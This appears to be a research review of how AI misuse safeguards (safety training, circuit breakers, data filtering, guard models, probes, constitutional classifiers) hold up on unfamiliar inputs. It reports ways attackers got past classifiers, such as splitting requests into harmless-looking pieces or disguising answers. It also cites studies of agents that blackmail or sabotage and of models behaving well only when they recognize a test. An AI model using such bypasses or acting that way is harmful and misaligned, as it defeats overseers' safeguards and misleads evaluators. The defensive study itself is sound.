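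One remedy rewards a model for reasoning about safety as thoroughly as the prompt requires, and penalizes unnecessary length. It lowered the success rate of attacks on a DeepSeek reasoning model from 68.7% to 5.6% on the WildJailbreak benchmark. But the training data deliberately included indirect and complex jailbreaks, so wider coverage may explain some of the improvement. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) also found that reasoning with guidelines helps against unfamiliar attacks, though this approach did worse than the best existing methods on some of them.

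### Do reasons carry further than examples?

Clearer evidence comes from experiments that used the same model and changed only the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. This is misconduct by the model rather than a user, but it raises the same question about training. Nearly all the conversations used to train Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tools, and the researchers attribute the misconduct largely to the shortage of examples with tools.

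Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, all showing an assistant that behaved well, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asked for advice about their own dilemma. In these conversations the assistant had no tools and no decision to make, so they differ much more from the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of alignment than models trained on scenarios like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

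More varied training data also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations, even though the tools were of no use for the request. This produced a small but significant improvement in the agent scenarios. Raghunathan's thesis predicts this kind of result, since the added variety reduced failures in situations that the training data did not include.

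Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, without teaching it a written policy. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one that had the same amount of training without the data used to reward these traits. Rewarding the traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. The model was harder to push into harmful behavior with adversarial prompts, but just as easy to steer toward good health advice.

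It also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a comparison model did, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the added resistance may not come from the traits. The broad gains still show that training on a written policy is not the only kind that can generalize far from its examples.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and its partners used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. A model could produce the same drop by behaving well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which took part in the study, therefore argues that this kind of training should also work when a model can tell whether it is being tested. The same applies to misuse safeguards,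 because test prompts are often more blatant than a careful attacker's requests.

### Changing the model's internal states

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks that its developers have generated, but in the Purple Problem it failed against new attacks. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for the worst change to the model's activations instead of the worst prompt. With *h* for the activations and δ for the change, its objective in simplified form is

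$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For a harmful request, the target output *y* would be a refusal. Every jailbreak has to change the model's activations to change its answer. A model that still refuses after any change to its activations of size up to ε should therefore resist every jailbreak that changes them by less than ε, including ones nobody has thought of. As with other worst-case training, the difficulty is choosing how large ε should be.

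Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced the same year, act on the activations that accompany harmful output. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\max(0,\cos(h^\theta,h^0))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\lVert h^\theta-h^0\rVert\big],$$

where *h*⁰ are the original model's activations and *h*<sup>θ</sup> those of the model in training. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, so a model that starts to give a harmful answer tends to lapse into nonsense. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were, which limits the cost to ability and the risk of over-refusal. Unlike activation-level consistency training, the method does not need the model to have a good answer that it can copy.

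Circuit breakers can interrupt an answer after it has begun, so they address a weakness of shallow safety alignment. They should also depend less on how a request is worded, as long as harmful answers produce similar activations whatever the prompt. Ivanova found that the model's activations barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Tajik and Bashkir, so that assumption may fail in such languages. Irpan and colleagues also note practical drawbacks, since circuit breakers require curated harmful and harmless data, and latent adversarial training requires searching for the worst-case change to the model's activations throughout training.

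Both methods did well in their developers' own tests, but later attacks were more successful. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers, among other defenses, with attacks adapted to the defenses. Attacks spread over several messages have also got past models with such defenses. Training on internal states thus makes attacks harder but doesn't cover everything an attacker can do.

### Starting in pretraining

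When safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model may fall back on behavior it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in one of their sabotage scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The harmful answers in Pathmanathan and Huang's study resembled those of the original model, which also suggests this. Developers could therefore try to improve the behavior the model falls back on.

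This usually requires no new training objective. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from an altered collection of documents *D*′:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) changes the pretraining data partly by rewriting sensitive text. One format turns the text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent keeps the original ideas but rephrases anything harmful and explains why it is sensitive. The model then learns about a dangerous subject and the reasons for caution from the same documents.

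Developers can also add synthetic documents about how an AI should behave to the usual training data. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), this improves a model's behavior, complements later safety training and has only a marginal effect on general abilities. Because it fits into existing training procedures, developers may be more willing to adopt it than a method that needs new algorithms.

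Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar idea at a later stage, by further training pretrained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents about principles persisted through reinforcement learning. Models learned the principles better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and they did not test whether the training stops users from getting harmful help.

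A practical drawback of intervening during pretraining is that developers can't cheaply repeat it if the policy changes, whereas they can replace a few thousand refusal examples. Pretraining documents are therefore better suited to teaching lasting principles than detailed rules about, say, which biological experiments a model may discuss.

### Removing the knowledge

Unlike these methods, data filtering is meant to remove a model's harmful ability, not just its tendency to use it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make their safeguards harder to remove.

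The task inference account of refusal explains why filtering could hold up under shift. Refusal training changes the probability that a model tries to answer, which can be very different for an unfamiliar prompt. Filtering changes what the model can produce when it does try, so refusals are just as unreliable as before, but their failure matters much less. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which attempts to answer a harmful request 1% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Tajik, has a 5% chance of getting the dangerous details right after filtering. A user would then obtain them in 0.05% of attempts in English and 4.5% in Tajik.

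This also explains why filtering resists tampering. Training on a few harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. Undoing filtering requires finding the missing material and teaching it to the model, which takes more data, more computation and some knowledge of the subject.

The experiments with CLIP suggest that a filter must remove related material as well as the most obvious examples. Deleting only the training images most similar to the test sketches slightly lowered CLIP's accuracy on those sketches, whereas deleting nearly all drawings and paintings more than halved its accuracy on such images. By analogy, removing only the most explicit documents about a weapon may achieve little, because a model can learn much of the same material from related ones. Language models can also work out missing steps, so a filter that is adequate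 for a weak model may be inadequate for a stronger one.

Broad filtering interferes with more legitimate uses. A model that knows little virology is less useful both to someone planning an attack and to someone developing a vaccine. For the vaccine developer, this is much like over-refusal, except that the model may give a wrong answer where a safety-trained one would decline. In June 2026 Anthropic described a method that could reduce this problem by separating dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, instead of deleting it. The method isolates this knowledge in modules that developers can switch on or off.

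Filtering also does little when the model can get the information elsewhere. A model that never learned a procedure can still follow it in a document the user supplies, and an agent with web access may find such a document on its own. Filtering doesn't suit harms that require no special knowledge, either. Any model that writes good business email can write a phishing message, and much of a cyberattack requires only ordinary programming skill.

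### How unfamiliar were the tests?

A method can do well on new requests without being able to handle a new kind of request. The experiments differ greatly in how far they moved from their training data:

| Experiment | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues, jailbreaks | HarmBench requests in several jailbreak formats | Other requests, in both old and new formats |
| Han and colleagues, jailbreaks | 100 requests in role-play scenarios | 100 other requests in similar scenarios, and an adaptive attacker |
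| Han and colleagues, safety warnings | Questions from some subject areas | Questions from other subject areas |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Conversations that give advice | Scenarios in which the model acts as an agent |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations about health | Deception, cheating and other behavior outside health |

Irpan and colleagues' average does not separate familiar jailbreak formats from unfamiliar ones. If half the prompts used familiar formats and none of those succeeded, an overall attack success rate of 5.7% would mean a rate of 11.4% on the unfamiliar half. The adaptive attacker in Han and colleagues' experiment is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts, but its examples came from the same family of role-play jailbreaks, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness to encoded requests or rare languages.

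In a third experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to warn of relevant hazards, such as the choking risk when a parent asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. On subject areas missing from the training data, on-policy training beat supervised fine-tuning in two of three models and matched it in the third. However, on-policy training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions from 0.89 to 0.81, partly because the model refused some of them.

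Training on reasons and on general traits gave encouraging results under the widest shifts, from advice to action and from health to other subjects. But no user in the agent scenarios was searching for a prompt that would make the model misbehave. A comparable test for misuse would leave one whole kind of jailbreak, such as role play, out of the training data, then measure attack success on that kind alone. CLIP looked much less robust to sketches when tested this way, and safety-trained models could also look less robust to jailbreaks.

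## Do separate misuse classifiers hold up on new data?

Developers can retrain or replace a misuse classifier without changing the model it protects, which makes it easier to fix than refusals trained into the model itself. But a classifier learns from examples, and one that looks nearly perfect in ordinary tests can do much worse on prompts from a source it never trained on. Developers have reduced this weakness by generating training data in many forms and paying people to attack the classifier. Most of the evidence that this works comes from the developers' own tests, and much of it concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

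### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training data. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, they divide the collection into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the collection combines several datasets, the training and test data both contain examples from each one, so the score measures in-distribution performance.

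Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a stricter method. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on every dataset but one and tests it on the one left out. With 𝒟 for the whole collection and *D*<sub>i</sub> for the missing dataset, the score is

$$\text{score}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big).$$

The collection combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained simple activation probes on four language models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, and measured their success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability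 that a random malicious prompt *x*⁺ gets a higher score *s* than a random harmless one *x*⁻, counting ties as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x^+)=s(x^-)\big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results were:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
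| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% when tested on datasets left out of its training. Part of this increase may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. Fomin had to pool them because many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts.

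Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem, and it fell too. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison between probes that trained on the rest of the dataset and probes that did not. For Llama, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
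| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless work emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated contexts and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, but sampling can hardly explain differences of 15 to 25 points. A misplaced threshold may explain some of these differences. Fomin used the same threshold throughout, although the best threshold varied widely depending on which dataset was left out.

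The probe's performance also depended on the language model. With Llama, it caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset it had not been trained on, but it caught none with the smaller Qwen model.

Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests. The Llama probe caught about 71% of these when one dataset was left out at a time, but 45% when both were. The drop resembles CLIP's on sketches when it was trained without drawings. The two datasets contain only 920 prompts in total, and most of the malicious prompts in the collection are injections or attempts to extract a password. The overall averages are therefore better evidence about detectors of those attacks than about filters for weapons questions.

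### Recognizing the dataset instead of the harm

A classifier can learn a shortcut when all the examples from one dataset have the same label. If every Enron email in the collection is harmless, any feature typical of Enron emails predicts the label, and the classifier can score well without learning what makes an email malicious. The shortcut raises cross-validation scores because the test data also contains Enron emails.

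The information needed for the shortcut is easy to find in a model's activations. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each meant to represent one concept.

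To look for features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weight *w*<sub>j</sub> that the full classifier gives feature *j* with the weight it gets when dataset *i* is missing:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Coefficient retention is near 1 if a feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight from 1.00 to 0.03, retention is 0.03, and the feature was useful mainly because of that dataset. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating harm to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

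Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 in Llama and 22 in Gemma. Six of Llama's 14 also appeared much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple frequency check. The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, though, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of features below it from 14% to 56%.

Removing Llama's 14 features lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. The drop also occurred outside single-label datasets, with an average gap of 12.5 points in the five datasets that had a reasonable mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

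Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this kind of shift, including training against a second network that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting suspect features. They changed overall accuracy on new datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, which suggests that the classifier's access to information about a prompt's source dataset is not the only problem.

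The worst of the seven remedies removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified which dataset an example came from. Detection of one set of malicious emails rose by 21.4 points, but detection of the injections in InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify attacks, so removing them deprives the classifier of information it needs. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and better versions may exist.

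### Guard models on new prompts

Several companies publish misuse classifiers, often called guard models, for other developers. Fomin tested one of these, Meta's LlamaGuard, on the same collection and found that it caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. A guard model can therefore have the same weakness as the refusals it is supposed to back up.

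Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% on the public prompts.

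These figures are hard to compare because the two sets have different compositions. Of the new prompts, 135 should be refused and 10 allowed, while 500 of the 1,300 public prompts should be allowed. A guard that allowed everything would be right 38% of the time on the public set and 7% of the time on the new one. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow a fairer comparison. The last two columns below give the share of harmful prompts each guard must have caught, with a range because Young does not report the results for the ten harmless new prompts separately:

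| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains about as large. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught roughly half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 6.5-point loss may be due entirely to the different mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. It is still a weak classifier, since it also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Young found that it answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%. Some of these answers contained the harmful content that the guard should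 have blocked.

The new prompts also differ from the public ones in framing, since most present a request as research or company business, which Young expected to work. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result, but large enough that the guards' ranking on the new set is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that some of the labels are debatable. One published example, from a category of borderline questions, is about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young counted 88% of the guards' decisions in that category as wrongly allowing harmful prompts. Another example is a customer's request for a late refund because of a death in the family. Guards are arguably right to allow both. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the guards' developers had written different policies. Some of the drop may therefore be concept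 shift, a change in what counts as the correct answer, rather than a failure to recognize familiar harms in new words.

Young suggests that guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which would inflate the first score, but could not confirm this. Buyers who want to know how a guard will perform need new prompts labeled under their own policies, including enough harmless ones to measure false alarms.

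### Training data written from a policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to train classifiers for distribution shift from the start. The training data is based on a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate these examples, paraphrase them and put them into the form of known jailbreaks, alone or in combination. Anthropic also instructs a model to invent new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations to limit false alarms.

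Anthropic fine-tuned language models on this material to make two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt, and the other screens the main model's answer as it is generated and can stop it at any token. If the policy changes, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by prototype classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for use in a product.

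The researchers then built less restrictive classifiers for chemical weapons content and tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

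This is a stronger test than ordinary cross-validation, and the result is much better than the guard models' results. However, the test covers new ways of asking but not new kinds of harm, because all the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the larger collection of jailbreak attempts that included the 5,681, which may have improved the result slightly.

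One experiment by Sharma and colleagues is directly relevant to Raghunathan's thesis. When they transformed the training examples in more ways, the classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. More training data and larger classifiers also helped. In Young's comparison, however, the smaller LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma models were more accurate than the larger ones. Sharma and colleagues' evidence about size is better because they compared classifiers at a fixed false-alarm rate, whereas the models Young compared differed in how readily they blocked prompts.

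### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Some attackers later got past the two-classifier system by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. Such attacks make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the difference between the two figures suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

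Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads the model's output together with the prompt. This classifier needed more compute, so the researchers reduced the amount in two steps. First they added a small classifier that screened every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations and, for the exchanges it passed on, combined its score with the larger classifier's.

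The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of those too. The researchers first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get *z̄*<sub>t</sub>, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the loss at each token by how suspicious the probe already was there:

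$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, σ turns a score into a probability, *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer now adds almost nothing to the loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot, as it should, because a single flag stops the answer.

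The researchers paid people to attack each system with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Added computing cost, earlier system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
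| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the last one would add less than 1%. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

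The gain in security is less certain. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. But the researchers changed the questions and payments along the way, so the testers did not face identical conditions.

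Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. For the system in the third row, the paid testers found no attack that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. As with the worst-case examples earlier, a low rate of successful attacks over many attempts does not rule out one very damaging attack.

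The overall refusal rate also doesn't show differences between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the 2025 classifiers raised more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary ones. A chemist may therefore be refused much more often than average.

One comparison of probes and classifiers used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. This is similar to leaving out a dataset, with the shift coming from the attacker's style. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks. However, the researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and probes have serious difficulty with long exchanges.

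### Longer contexts

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* finds that existing probes handle the shift from short to long inputs badly. The researchers worked on detecting misuse for cyberattacks, where the input may include whole files of code or a long conversation.

Simple arithmetic suggests why length could matter. Suppose a probe raises an alarm when any token's score passes the threshold, and each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others. In a harmless text of *T* tokens, the chance of a false alarm is

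$$1-(1-10^{-6})^T,$$

or about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 9.5% for 100,000. A probe that averages the scores over the whole text avoids this problem but can miss a short harmful passage. A hundred harmful tokens make up 10% of the shorter text and only 0.1% of the longer one. Either way, a threshold that works on short conversations is wrong for long ones, even if the harmful passage itself looks completely familiar.

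The Google researchers designed new kinds of probe that coped with long inputs. To generalize broadly to the other shifts they tested, including conversations with many turns and attackers who adapted to the probe, the probes also needed varied training data. So changing how a probe combines its scores can fix a shift that developers have identified, but other shifts still require varied data.

Probes worked best when paired with a language model instructed to act as a classifier, and the pair still needed little compute. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

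### Anthropic's release pause

Google's probes and Anthropic's classifiers protect models in everyday use, but in 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, disclosed the pause on November 30 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

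That explanation identifies the inadequate safeguard but not what was wrong with it. The passage doesn't specify the kind of misuse, an error rate or a test. The classifiers may have missed too many harmful requests, blocked too many harmless ones, or done worse on the requests a more capable model would attract.

In cybersecurity, it can be hard to reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time. Anthropic wants people to use Claude Fable 5 to search their own code for vulnerabilities, but an attacker could use the same ability to prepare a break-in. The company therefore trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless, instead of blocking the whole subject. However, two users may send nearly identical requests with different intentions, and a classifier can't identify which of them is the attacker, however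 varied its training data.

The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although CyberScoop treats them as one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it.

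A safeguard can also fail because it is not switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, citing the company's own risk report, that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. In the 2025 test of the prototype, a programming error caused a similar but smaller fault by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. Better generalization would not have prevented either fault. Amodei's quoted explanation does not connect the pause with the contractor chats.

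His wording does imply that the required standard rises with the model's abilities. If *N* harmful requests arrive, the classifier misses a share *m* of them, and each miss does an average harm *h*, the expected harm is

$$N\,m\,h.$$

A more capable model raises *h*, and may raise *N* by attracting more attackers. If both double, the classifier's miss rate has to fall to a quarter of what it was to keep the expected harm the same.

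## Can failures be predicted before they happen?

Developers can often estimate, without labels, how much accuracy a classifier will lose on new data. Predicting which harmful requests will get past a safeguard is harder, partly because models trained in the same way fail on different requests. A system could instead recognize unfamiliar inputs and handle them cautiously, but this does little against harmful requests that look ordinary.

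### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company that takes an image classifier to a new country can easily collect pictures there, but labeling them costs time and money. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, a paper Raghunathan co-wrote, found a way to estimate accuracy from unlabeled pictures. It relies on agreement, the share of inputs to which two models *h* and *h*′ give the same answer:

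$$\mathrm{Agr}(h,h')=P_x\big(h(x)=h'(x)\big).$$

Under many natural shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall along a line. Baek and colleagues found that when they do, the agreement between pairs of neural networks falls along nearly the same line. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit, a transformation much like the logit, the two relationships are

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}})+b,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{original}})+b.$$

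To use this, developers run several models on both datasets, compute the agreement between each pair, and fit *a* and *b*. If the points lie close to a line, they apply the same *a* and *b* to each model's known accuracy on the original data. For ImageNetV2, agreement gives *a* = 0.972 and *b* = −0.274, so a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 64.9%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 62.9%, so the agreement-based estimate is about 2 points too high.

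A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Write *u* for a model's transformed accuracy on the original data and *v* for the unknown one on the shifted data. For each pair,

$$\frac{v(h)+v(h')}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{shifted}})+a\left(\frac{u(h)+u(h')}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{original}})\right).$$

Three models give three such equations, enough to solve for each *v*. The table compares the average error of this version, in percentage points, with that of a leading method based on how confident each model is in its answers:

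| Shifted data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Error, agreement | Error, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tumor images from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

In the last two cases, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. Developers can see the poor fit for agreement without labels and know not to trust the estimate, but the confidence-based method provides no similar sign that its estimate is unreliable.

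Baek and colleagues do not explain why the two lines match. Of the kinds of model they tested, only neural networks showed the match, and even neural networks may not always show it. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), when models rely on spurious features, accuracy and agreement both follow a curve, and agreement lies above accuracy. An estimate based on agreement would then probably be too optimistic. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also cautions that the method does not work for every kind of shift.

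### Foundation models and refusals

Agreement is informative only if models make different mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same weights, so they may agree on shifted data even where they are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. The errors below are percentages of the true score, not percentage points:

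| What differs between copies | Corrupted images | Questions, Amazon text | Questions, Reddit text | Text classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only randomly initialized heads worked reliably. With them, agreement matched accuracy even in linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features, so the match may not be specific to neural networks. For language tasks, combining fine-tuned models from different families, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also worked. The method was unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, and the study left long written answers to future work.

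Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on refusals. A chat model refuses in writing, using the output layer it already has, so there is no new head to randomize. Misuse classifiers that do have a new head would be better candidates, but they face a problem common to all yes-or-no decisions. If two classifiers are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

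$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If two classifiers each catch a harmful request with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 82% whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, so two classifiers that miss nearly every harmful request in Tajik would agree as often as two that catch nearly all of them. Also, almost all requests in ordinary traffic are harmless, so overall agreement is a poor measure of the share of harmful requests that get through.

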